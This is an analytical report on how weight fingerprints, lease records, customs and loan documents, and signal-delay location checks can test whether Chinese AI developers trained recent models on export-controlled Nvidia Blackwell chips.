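A search of 6 trillion combinations will turn up some good matches by luck. Unemployment Labs expects the best chance match in a search of that size to reach about 8 sigma, which looks slightly cautious. If chance scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 6 trillion should be a little above 7 sigma, and a score of 8 or more should appear in only about one complete search in 260. The best scores for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reaches 20 sigma, so luck is not a serious explanation for these results.

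A systematic mistake could still produce a high score. For example, the thread formula might be wrong for some chip, or other hardware might use the same layout. DePue checked for such mistakes in three ways.

He first applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results agreed with the disclosures every time. This is good but not overwhelming evidence, since a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 24 right. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra is a useful test of the 152-SM class because its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. Its weights match 152 SMs.

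He also generated starting values on real chips, as the Russian security news site SecurityLab reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну* (2026), roughly "Six neural networks gave away a secret". For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 running ordinary PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them were identical to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived, and a GB200 reproduced all 13. He made the other four Blackwell identifications by calculation alone, though with the same formula.

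The last check was whether the chips could have come from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. An engineer can set AMD's MI300X accelerator to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then produces the same layouts as Nvidia's Blackwells. To tell the two makers' chips apart, he used a calculation in which they give very slightly different results. Owen reports that the difference affected 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of these and AMD's for none, which rules out AMD for that model.

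The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD chips very unlikely for those models, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. That seems right for 148 SMs, but the case is a little weaker for 152, which is exactly half of the 304 units in a full MI300X. The possibility matters to a verifier because a Chinese developer could conceivably have imported some MI300Xs lawfully, at least for the later models. The chip has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's published figures, just under the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case licences since January 2026. No report suggests that any of the four developers imported them.

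### From the starting values to the rest of the training

Generating the starting values takes minutes, compared with months for training, so a developer could generate them on a few rented Blackwells, then copy them to a cluster of other chips and train there. The fingerprint would be the same as if the Blackwells had done everything. DePue therefore writes that the fingerprint is evidence that Blackwells did the training, but not proof. In estimating how many chips each run needed, he assumes that the same hardware generated the starting values and did the training.

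Developers probably usually generate a model's starting weights on the same class of chip they train it on. A training program normally creates the weights on the chips assigned to the run, just before the first training step. A large model does not fit on one chip, so creating it elsewhere would mean reserving other machines and moving very large files, for no obvious benefit. The 24 disclosures also support this, although DePue presents them as a test of chip identification. Developers normally disclose the chips they trained on, while the method identifies the chips that generated the starting weights. If companies often switched chip class between generating the weights and training, some of the 24 disclosures should have disagreed with the method's results.

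A change of hardware later in a run is more plausible. Developers save versions of a model during training, so one whose lease expires or whose new cluster is ready can continue from the latest version on different chips. The fingerprint would not show such a move in either direction. For example, the main weights of Kimi K2.7-Code date from Moonshot's Hopper period, whatever chips the company used to adapt them. The newest Alibaba and Tencent models could also have started on Hopper and finished on Blackwell.

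Fingerprints also pass from one model to another. If another company downloads DeepSeek-V4-Flash, trains it further and releases the result under a new name, the new model will still match a B200 or B300, even if that company has never used either chip. A verifier should therefore check whether the model's seed is the same as an older model's before treating a match as evidence about the developer.

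A verifier could test the later training directly with the developer's cooperation, but not from published weights alone. Different types of GPU give slightly different results for the same training step, even with the same data and seed, and the differences grow as training continues. A verifier with the training data, the software and two successive saved versions of the model could in principle repeat the training between them on each type of chip and see which result came closest to the later version.

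### The limits of a Hopper match

The H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 SMs, so the method cannot distinguish them. Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the links between chips without changing the number of SMs. The H200 uses the H100's processor with more and faster memory. Where the table above lists an H800, the developer identified the chip.

Export controls treat these chips very differently. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until the US tightened its rules in October 2023, and any that arrived before then are lawful. It could never freely sell the H100 there, and the H200 became available under licence only in 2026. But a model trained on rented H100s in Malaysia has the same fingerprint as one trained on old H800s in Beijing. The fingerprint therefore cannot establish a mismatch in chip type for a Hopper model, and the verifier has to fall back on chip-hours.

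The H20 has 78 SMs, so it would have given a different result. A match to a Hopper chip with 132 SMs at least shows that the developer did not generate the starting values on H20s.

### Whether the SM count is a clue to location

A Blackwell match leaves few explanations, since nobody has reported a US licence for Blackwell exports to China. Apart from the AMD alternative, the developer either used Blackwells abroad, rented or its own, or used undeclared ones in China. A B300 has 148 SMs wherever it is installed, so the SM count cannot show whether the chip was in Johor or Shenzhen. Unemployment Labs says its findings do not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

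The difference between 148 and 152 SMs might still be an indirect clue. Nvidia's customers usually install B200s and B300s in servers of eight, which fit into many existing data centers. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor, and Nvidia sells them mainly as liquid-cooled racks of 72. Each rack weighs more than a tonne and draws far more power than a single server. The servers would be easier for a smuggler to ship, hide, and find a suitable building for. 152-SM chips should therefore be more common in openly built data centers abroad than in hidden ones in China.

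Reported rentals include rack systems. The hardware planned for ByteDance in Malaysia consists of rack systems, and INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwells would fill about 32 racks of 72. But smuggled chips don't have to arrive as complete racks, and the disputed report about DeepSeek described dismantled hardware. The fingerprint also depends only on the chip, so a few GB200s in a smaller system would leave the same fingerprint as a full rack.

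Suppose that 60% of the Blackwells Chinese developers use abroad have 152 SMs, compared with 40% of those they use in China. With the earlier starting probabilities, a 152-SM match would raise the probability of rental from 60% to 67%, and a 148-SM match would lower it to 52%. Both shares are guesses because nobody has published the real ones, so a verifier should not put much weight on a shift of this size.

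DeepSeek's two models are another reason to be cautious about inferring from the SM count whether chips were rented or smuggled. If 152 SMs meant a rental and 148 meant smuggled servers, DeepSeek would have trained V4-Pro abroad and V4-Flash at home and released them in the same month. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that one supplier, at home or abroad, had both kinds of system.

### Replication, reception and evasion

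DePue put his verification code and samples of the weights on GitHub so that others could repeat some of the tests. SecurityLab reported that, as of 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. It would be most useful to repeat the tests on the five models for which AMD chips remain possible, ideally with access to both makers' chips. The four developers do not appear to have responded to the findings publicly. Any of them could do much to settle the matter by publishing its seed and naming the hardware it used.

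Some descriptions of the work, including DePue's own, overstate it. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) quotes his claim on X of "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell chips, but calls the evidence circumstantial. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...* describes it as strong evidence that the chips were used for training. Both judgments are defensible if they refer to different claims. The evidence that Blackwell chips generated the starting values is close to conclusive for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and very strong for the other five. There is good circumstantial evidence that Blackwells did the training.

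The method will probably become less reliable now that developers know about it. A developer can choose a long random seed, or generate the starting values on an ordinary processor, where the number of SMs does not affect them. Overwriting the unused rows before publication would remove the clearest traces, but not the faint ones in the trained weights.

Developers could also forge the fingerprint. The Hopper layout is a rule for arranging numbers, so a programmer can reproduce it without a Hopper chip, load the result into a new model and train that model on Blackwells. The six models came out before DePue published, so their developers had little reason to do this. From 2027 they will have a reason to fake a Hopper fingerprint, but hardly any Chinese developer would want to fake a Blackwell one. A Blackwell match in a later model will therefore still be informative, while a Hopper match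 may mean very little.

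## Testing whether a claimed rental fits the training run

A developer whose model looks like it was trained on Blackwell chips may say it rented them in Malaysia. Such a vague claim is almost impossible to disprove, because Malaysia has so many chips. Owen cites an Epoch AI estimate that the country imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, roughly 100 times as many as a large Chinese training run seems to need. To test the claim, a verifier needs the exact chip model, the number of chips, the dates of access and the address of every site.

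The verifier can then compare the lease with the training run. The chips must have been of the right type and supplied enough chip-hours. They must have been ready before training began, and the developer must have kept access to them until it ended. The links between the chips must also have been fast enough for them to work together on a single run.

### How many chips the runs needed

Unemployment Labs estimated the number of chips for five of the six Blackwell models. It gave no separate figure for Kimi K3.1-Pro, which may be K3 with extra training. The estimates assume six operations per active parameter per token of training data, where active parameters are those the model uses for a given piece of text and a token is a word or part of one. They also assume 35% utilisation, a run of two to three months (six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash), and training on the same hardware that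 generated the starting values.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | Approximate chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 4.1 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 4.5 million |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 1.0 million |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 2.5 million |

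The last column multiplies the middle of the best estimate by the middle of the assumed run length, which is 49 days for V4-Flash and 75 days for the others.

The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and Owen notes that Unemployment Labs says it is not confident in the numbers. Even with better data about a model, the range can still be wide. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, yet the highest chip estimate is still eight times the lowest. Most of that spread must come from not knowing how efficiently the chips ran and for how long.

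The table covers only the final training runs. Developers also use chips for experiments and failed attempts, so a lease that matches the table exactly would leave no compute for that work.

### Chip type and chip-hours

The chip type is the quickest thing to check, because the SM count recovered from the weights narrows it down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fingerprint matches a GB200 or GB300, so a lease of B200s of any size cannot explain it. Those B200s could still have done some of the training, since the fingerprint comes only from the weights' starting values.

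The verifier should use the server's model number, because people use the chip names loosely. Press reports call the chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia B200s, but they also describe racks of 72, which is how Nvidia mainly sells GB200s and GB300s. This check is much less useful when an AI model's fingerprint matches Hopper, because the fingerprint cannot distinguish H100s from H800s.

To see how the chip-hours work out, take an invented developer that released a model on 1 July 2026. Its run needed 2,500 Blackwell chips for 75 days:

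2,500 × 75 × 24 = 4.5 million chip-hours

A lease of 3,000 chips for 90 days supplies 6.48 million chip-hours, so it could cover the run. A lease of 256 chips for 90 days supplies about 0.55 million, or 12% of what the run needed. Those 256 chips would have needed two years to complete it. A lease of 10,000 chips that began on 10 July could not have contributed, because the model was already public.

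The lease should have some hours to spare, since operators hold servers back in case others fail. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s on which several companies, including the South Korean firms SKT and Upstage, trained a model in the second half of 2025. That cluster, about the size estimated for MiniMax-M3, kept three of its 63 servers as spares. At that rate, about 2,860 of the 3,000 leased chips would be working at any time, comfortably more than the run needed.

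### Delivery and unbroken access

Only chip-hours within the training period count, and the verifier often knows only the model's release date. Main training ends well before release. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a separate phase after main training, in which DeepSeek trained specialist versions of the model on particular subjects and then combined their abilities in a single model.

If the invented developer spent two months on such tuning and testing, its main training ran from 15 February to 30 April. A 90-day lease from 1 February would have left two weeks for preparation and supplied 5.4 million chip-hours during the run. A lease that began in mid-May could have helped only with the tuning.

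Newly delivered chips may not be ready to train anything. Training on the cluster that Lablup describes ran into software that did not yet support the B200, and loading the data once took more than eight hours. A storage bottleneck appeared only when about 60 servers worked together, so tests on two to four servers had missed it. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reported that nobody had yet done a large training run on GB200 racks, because of immature software and poor reliability. A lease of GB200 racks from spring 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of a training run that summer. If the invented developer's chips had become usable only on 1 March, they would have supplied 4.39 million chip-hours by the end of April, slightly less than the run needed.

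Short interruptions do not count as a loss of access. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 chips, and cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips. After a failure, engineers restart the job from the last saved version of the model, usually within hours. During a gap of several weeks, however, the developer may have moved the saved version to other chips and continued training. The verifier should subtract those weeks from the lease and ask where the model was during that time.

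The chips may also have moved. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) gives a disputed account in which DeepSeek's smuggled chips were installed in data centers abroad, passed an inspection there by server companies, and were then dismantled and shipped to China. If that happened, the delivery papers and the inspection report could both have been genuine. If the invented developer's 3,000 chips had left the site on 1 March, they would have supplied only about 1 million chip-hours of the run abroad, or 22%. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the chips were there in April as well as in February.

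### Whether the chips could work as one cluster

Six leases of 500 chips in six countries supply as many chip-hours as one lease of 3,000, but they would be much harder to use to train one model. In ordinary training, all the chips must combine their results after every step before any can start the next. Lablup's servers each had links of 3.2 terabits per second for this, and one slow server could delay the entire job.

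The figures in *DeepSeek-V4* show how much data would have to travel between sites. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, with up to 94.4 million per step, so training took at least 350,000 steps. In a 75-day run, that leaves at most about 18.5 seconds per step. If two sites each trained a full copy of the model, they would have to exchange proposed adjustments to 1.6 trillion parameters at every step. At two bytes per parameter, each site would send 3.2 terabytes, which would take about 85 minutes at 5 gigabits per second. To keep up, the sites would need a link of roughly 1.4 terabits per second.

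A link that fast is realistic between neighboring buildings, and large companies can build one over longer distances. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets distant data centers work on one training job. A developer renting from several unrelated operators is unlikely to have such a network.

Some newer training methods need much less communication between sites. In one called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further by letting sites continue without waiting for slow or broken ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this version was used to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 1/236 of the bandwidth of ordinary training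 and matched the quality of training at a single site. If V4-Pro could have achieved the same saving, it would have needed a link of about 6 gigabits per second instead of 1.4 terabits.

A claim that several distant sites shared a run is therefore not absurd, but V4-Pro has more than 130 times as many parameters as the model in that demonstration. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes an ordinary training system, in which chips exchange results at every step. A developer making this claim should be able to describe the links between its sites and the training method it used. Training across distant sites also complicates the check on chip type, because the sites can use different generations of chips in the same run.

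Using several sites one after another is much easier, because the developer only has to copy the saved model from one to the next. The chip-hours from all the leases can then be added together, provided each cluster was large enough to do its share of the training in the time available.

### When the lease covers only part of the run

The 256-chip lease leaves 3.95 million chip-hours unexplained, which is the amount about 2,190 chips would supply in 75 days. The verifier should treat that remainder as unresolved.

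If a rental covers less than the best estimate of the chips needed but still falls within the estimate's range, the shortfall is weak evidence of other hardware. Suppose DeepSeek produced a lease for 1,000 GB200s lasting the whole V4-Pro run. That would cover half or less of the best estimate, but the range starts at 750, so those chips could have done all the training. A lease for 256 would cover only about a third of the low end, so much of the computing must have been done elsewhere.

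The same number of B200s would be just enough for MiniMax-M3, whose range starts at 200, but only if nearly every assumption favoured MiniMax. If a lease is much shorter or longer than the assumed training run, the verifier should compare chip-hours instead of chips.

A significant remainder does not show that the developer has undeclared chips at home. The developer may have a second lease, own chips abroad, or have split the work across different hardware. For example, the 256 Blackwells could have generated the starting values and done 12% of the main training, while older, lawfully held chips did the rest. At ChinaTalk's rate of about 2.5 H100s per B200, the missing 3.95 million chip-hours would require around 5,500 H100-class chips for 75 days. That is nearly three times the number DeepSeek disclosed for V3, so the verifier can reasonably ask where they are.

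Later tuning may not need Nvidia chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the parameters of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. A lease of B200s might explain only the small Blackwell part of Kimi K2.7-Code, the mixed model.

For these reasons, the verifier should ask for separate accounts of the starting values, the main training and the tuning, each giving the chips used, the place and the dates. The main training deserves the most attention, because the estimates in the table are for that phase. A developer that accounts for the starting values and the tuning but is vague about the main training has left most of the gap unexplained.

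### What a fitting lease proves

A lease that passes all five tests shows that the developer could have trained the model on those chips, though the developer may have used them for something else. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster, for example, is large enough for at least the low end of the best estimate for every model in the table, but its size alone does not show that any of them was trained on it.

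The most obvious alternative use for the leased chips is serving users. In the invented case, the run needed 2,500 of the 3,000 leased chips. If users' requests occupied more than 500 of them throughout the run, too few were left for training.

The developer may also have used the rented chips to train another model. A lease that supplies 6.48 million chip-hours could cover one run of 4.5 million, but not two. A verifier examining several models from one company should therefore subtract the hours already credited to earlier models before testing the next.

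A lease that fits the training run still makes rental somewhat more likely. Suppose that 90% of developers that rented chips for a run could produce a fitting lease, and that 45% of those that trained elsewhere could too, because they rent chips for other work. A fitting lease would then raise the probability of rental from the earlier 60% to 75%. If the developer opened all its contracts and none fitted, the probability would fall to about 21%.

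These percentages are guesses, and the 45% should be much higher for a company with a lease as large as Tencent's in Japan. Showing investigators such a lease would barely change the odds unless records of what the chips ran also linked them to the model.

A developer's refusal to show any lease should be treated as weaker evidence against the rental claim than a full search that finds no suitable rental. Cloud contracts are commercially sensitive, and since the US rule of November 2026 a developer has had another reason to protect its supplier.

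## Looking for undeclared chips inside the country

If a developer has opened all its contracts and none of them fits the training run, the probability of rental falls to about 21% on the earlier figures. Splitting the other 79% in the original proportions gives about 65% to undeclared hardware at home and 14% to chips the developer owns abroad. That is a good reason to look inside the country, but it isn't proof. Few verifiers will see all of a developer's contracts, and failing to find a lease without that access is much weaker evidence, because resellers and shell companies can hide a rental.

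Undeclared chips in China should leave their own evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, needed an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 GB200 or GB300 chips. If they were in China, someone bought up to 35 racks or the equivalent in parts, got them over the border, and found a building with enough electricity and cooling. Engineers there would have known what they were working on. The developer could also have rented undeclared chips from a Chinese operator, as Moonshot reportedly did with B300s, so even a genuine rental contract may be for chips in China.

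A trace is useful only if it distinguishes accelerators from other equipment, and undeclared accelerators from the ones China is known to have, but few traces do both.

### Customs records, resale and prices

Customs statistics are a poor way to identify AI hardware or track where it is. Trade codes generally put AI servers in the same categories as ordinary computers, so an import total in dollars shows little about what was imported. Records of individual shipments are more useful if they include the maker and the product. Trade data reviewed by Reuters listed Nvidia hardware arriving at the Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, between 2024 and 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). One supplier was a unit of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips.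 But even these detailed records show only where the hardware was when it arrived.

The Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported in July 2025 that Chinese rules allow such chips to be imported if they clear customs and the importer pays tax. A shipment that breaks US law can therefore be legal in China, and its Chinese customs papers won't mark it as smuggled.

Resale offers are easy to find. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip 'Blackwell' Distributed from China... Resold in Third Countries* relayed a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese sellers were offering Blackwell servers, some with delivery within six weeks. Such offers identify the chip but not the buyer, and the seller may have nothing in stock. Prices are a cruder guide. They can fall because more smuggled servers are arriving or because fewer people want them, and a fall doesn't help establish whether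 a particular developer bought any.

Even when a Chinese buyer clearly has restricted chips, it may be unclear when they arrived in China. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese entities had obtained such chips through local resellers after the US tightened its rules in November 2023. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the chips before the change, according to AsiaOne. Blackwell chips don't have this ambiguity, because exporters have always needed a US licence to ship them to China.

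### A rack in Shanghai

Loan documents can be much more precise. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 rack of 72 chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The loan papers included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026).

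The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 H200 servers, which would probably hold 256 chips in total. If it listed them for the same loan, they were in Shanghai months before the first sizeable licensed deliveries of H200s in summer 2026.

Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It described the rack as a sample and said it had obtained a US export licence before shipping it, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026; roughly, "GB300 turns up in Shanghai; Gigabyte protests: 'We are victims too'"). It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte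 Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one it had shipped.

That caution is reasonable, because a borrower can copy a serial number or pledge a machine that is somewhere else. But the simpler explanation is that the rack moved from Malaysia to China. Otherwise, Shuoyao would have had to give its lender the serial number of a real rack in Malaysia, which anyone could partly check online. Megaspeed, whose founder has links to the site, denies wrongdoing, and Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

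One rack is weak evidence about any particular model, because its 72 chips supply only about 130,000 chip-hours in 75 days, roughly 3% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed. The site may hold far more. Reuters found in Chinese central bank records that companies linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, had used up to $270 million in AI computing equipment to raise money, and much of that equipment was listed at the same data center. Nobody has shown that all of it was Blackwell hardware, but if it was, $270 million would buy about 3,900 chips at the price planned for ByteDance in Malaysia, enough for any of the runs in the earlier table.

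Shuoyao's $14 million loan is also oddly large, since a rack costs about $5 million at ByteDance's planned price. Either the collateral included other equipment or a rack is worth much more in Shanghai than in Johor.

Fortune reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of diversion and that these systems, at nearly two tons, were too big to smuggle easily. But if a GB300 rack can reach Shanghai, a fingerprint of 152 SMs is weaker evidence of an open data center abroad than the rack's bulk suggests. That fingerprint should therefore shift the estimate towards rental by even less than the small amount that seemed justified.

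Gigabyte says the export licence and the delivery to Malaysia were both genuine, so a verifier checking a rental should not take export and delivery papers as proof that the chips stayed in the country they were shipped to.

### DeepSeek and the dismantled servers

The best-known claim about hidden chips comes from The Information, which reported in December 2025, citing six people, that dealers had dismantled Blackwell servers at foreign data centers and smuggled several thousand chips into China for DeepSeek. The Decoder adds that the dealers moved the hardware through customs under false pretences. They reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport and maintain than full racks.

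Nvidia called the story far-fetched and said it follows up reports of smuggling. Its denial is weak evidence against the story, because inspectors reportedly saw real servers at the foreign sites, and Nvidia might not notice when the servers left.

In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwells, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment. A verifier can't tell whether the official had independent intelligence or relied partly on the same people as The Information, so the two reports should count as less than two separate pieces of evidence.

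The weights that DeepSeek published in April allow a partial check of the official's account, covering the chip type but not the location. The official was right about the chip type, at least for the chips used to generate the weights' starting values. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips, but DeepSeek left hundreds of rows in V4-Flash nearly unchanged from their starting values. The eight-chip servers fit the fingerprint in V4-Flash well, which matches B200 or B300 chips. They fit the one in V4-Pro less well, which matches GB200 or GB300 chips.

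### Power, satellite images and staff accounts

Inner Mongolia also shows the limits of looking for a cluster from outside. At about 120 kilowatts each, 35 racks would need about 4.2 megawatts before cooling, which a factory or an ordinary data center can easily use. Training keeps chips busy day and night, so its power demand is unusually steady, but some industrial processes and Huawei chips run just as steadily.

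DeepSeek is building a site in Inner Mongolia that may eventually draw about a gigawatt, and it plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators there to serve users, according to TechNode (2026). The hypothetical 35 racks would draw about 0.4% of that power, so an analyst could not detect them from the site's electricity bills. Even a complete count of accelerators would have to be accurate to within about 1.5% to reveal 2,500 extra among 160,000.

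Satellite images can reveal new halls, cooling units and electrical substations, which distinguish a large data center from a warehouse fairly well, but they can't show whether the chips inside are Nvidia's or Huawei's. Thirty-five racks would fit in a room smaller than a tennis court, so a smuggler could put them in an existing building without changing anything visible from above.

Power data is more useful for ruling sites out. If a developer's only known Chinese site has a two-megawatt connection, it can't have run 35 of these racks at full power. If a verifier can rule out every known site, the only domestic explanations left are a hidden site or another company's data center.

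People who worked on a cluster know what type of chip it used and may know how the chips arrived, but their accounts are the hardest evidence to check. The six people who spoke to The Information were anonymous, and a source who only arranged shipping may not know which model the chips trained. The most valuable accounts include a detail that someone else can check, such as a serial number, a delivery date or a photograph of the equipment in an identifiable room.

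### Prosecutions and the number of smuggled chips

Court cases provide better evidence that large-scale smuggling happens. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that they used false documents and staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, puts the scheme at $2.5 billion, about the planned cost of ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia. Super Micro's co-founder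 Wally Liaw denies the charges against him.

Other cases are less useful for explaining a model. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, over more than $300 million of servers. Prosecutors say he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and the FBI alleges that he sold to the Chinese government. If so, the servers may never have been available to a commercial AI developer. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three defendants tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips to send to China through Thailand, but an attempted purchase doesn't establish that any chips arrived.

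Prosecutors also catch only some smugglers, so adding up their cases would undercount the smuggled chips. The estimates described earlier try to include the rest. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The Blackwells for V4-Pro would be about 2% of the low end, so the uncertainty about the total hardly affects whether DeepSeek could have had them.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

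All of these traces depend on somebody noticing the chips after they have moved. If chips regularly verified their location, a move from Malaysia to Shanghai would show up within days.

GPS is an obvious candidate, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that a cheater can fake GPS signals for about $200 and that receivers may not work reliably inside data centers. The think tank prefers to measure signal delay. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. For a round trip of t milliseconds:

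maximum distance in km = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 km away. It could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 38 milliseconds. Hainan, the Chinese island, is closer, at about 2,000 km, so a reply in well under 20 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the mainland.

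The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route and every piece of equipment on the way adds delay. A chip in Johor might take 60 milliseconds to answer over a slow connection, which would be equally consistent with a chip in Shanghai. Repeating the test many times and keeping the fastest reply helps, since congestion can only add delay. IAPS puts the precision of these methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

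Signal delay is good for confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is, but poor for finding a hidden one, because a smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. For example, if a chip replied to a server in Taipei within 10 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,000 km of Taipei, and therefore far from Malaysia. Taipei is about 700 km from Shanghai, so this test could in theory place a chip in eastern China, but anyone hiding one in Shanghai would delay or block the reply.

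Some methods estimate distance from typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit. IAPS warns that a private line over unused "dark" fibre avoids the usual congestion and detours, so a chip on such a line can seem closer than it is. The 100t limit already assumes an ideal fibre, so a chip on ordinary dark fibre can't be farther away than that limit. Microwave links and hollow fibres carry signals about 50% faster, which would raise the limit to 150t. Even then, a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 km away.

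### Proving which chip answered

A quick reply is useful only if it comes from the chip being checked. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for chips in Shanghai. To prevent this, each chip needs a secret key that its owner can't read. The server sends a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature.

A relay in Singapore without the key has to forward the number to Shanghai and wait at least 38 milliseconds for the signed answer. The number must be unpredictable, or the chip could sign answers in advance and leave them with the relay. If somebody extracts the key from the chip, the relay can use it to sign answers itself, without that delay.

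Signing also takes time. If a chip needed 30 milliseconds to sign, it could not reply within 5 milliseconds even if it really were in Johor. A verifier might subtract 30 milliseconds from every reply time, but if the owner made the chip sign almost instantly, the chip could be up to 3,000 km farther away than the verifier calculated. Either signing has to be very fast, or the verifier has to accept a looser limit.

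Keys would still be a great improvement on labels, because a server with a copied serial number would fail a random challenge. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in 2025 cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers for the inspectors to find.

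Location checks don't work on a chip that never replies. Training doesn't need the internet, so a hidden cluster can run on a closed network. A verifier can treat silence as suspicious only if a registry lists the chip as one that should reply, which is why IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. Even with a registry, a silent chip may have failed, or its owner may have disconnected it for security reasons.

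### How close location checks are to use

IAPS thinks a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In December 2025, Nvidia was developing a location feature for Blackwell and later chips, according to The Decoder, which cited Reuters. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require such a feature. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking provisions untested and possibly infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

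The Act might not lead to signal-delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections. She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, so that nobody has time to move equipment. The dummy servers and copied serial numbers support her argument.

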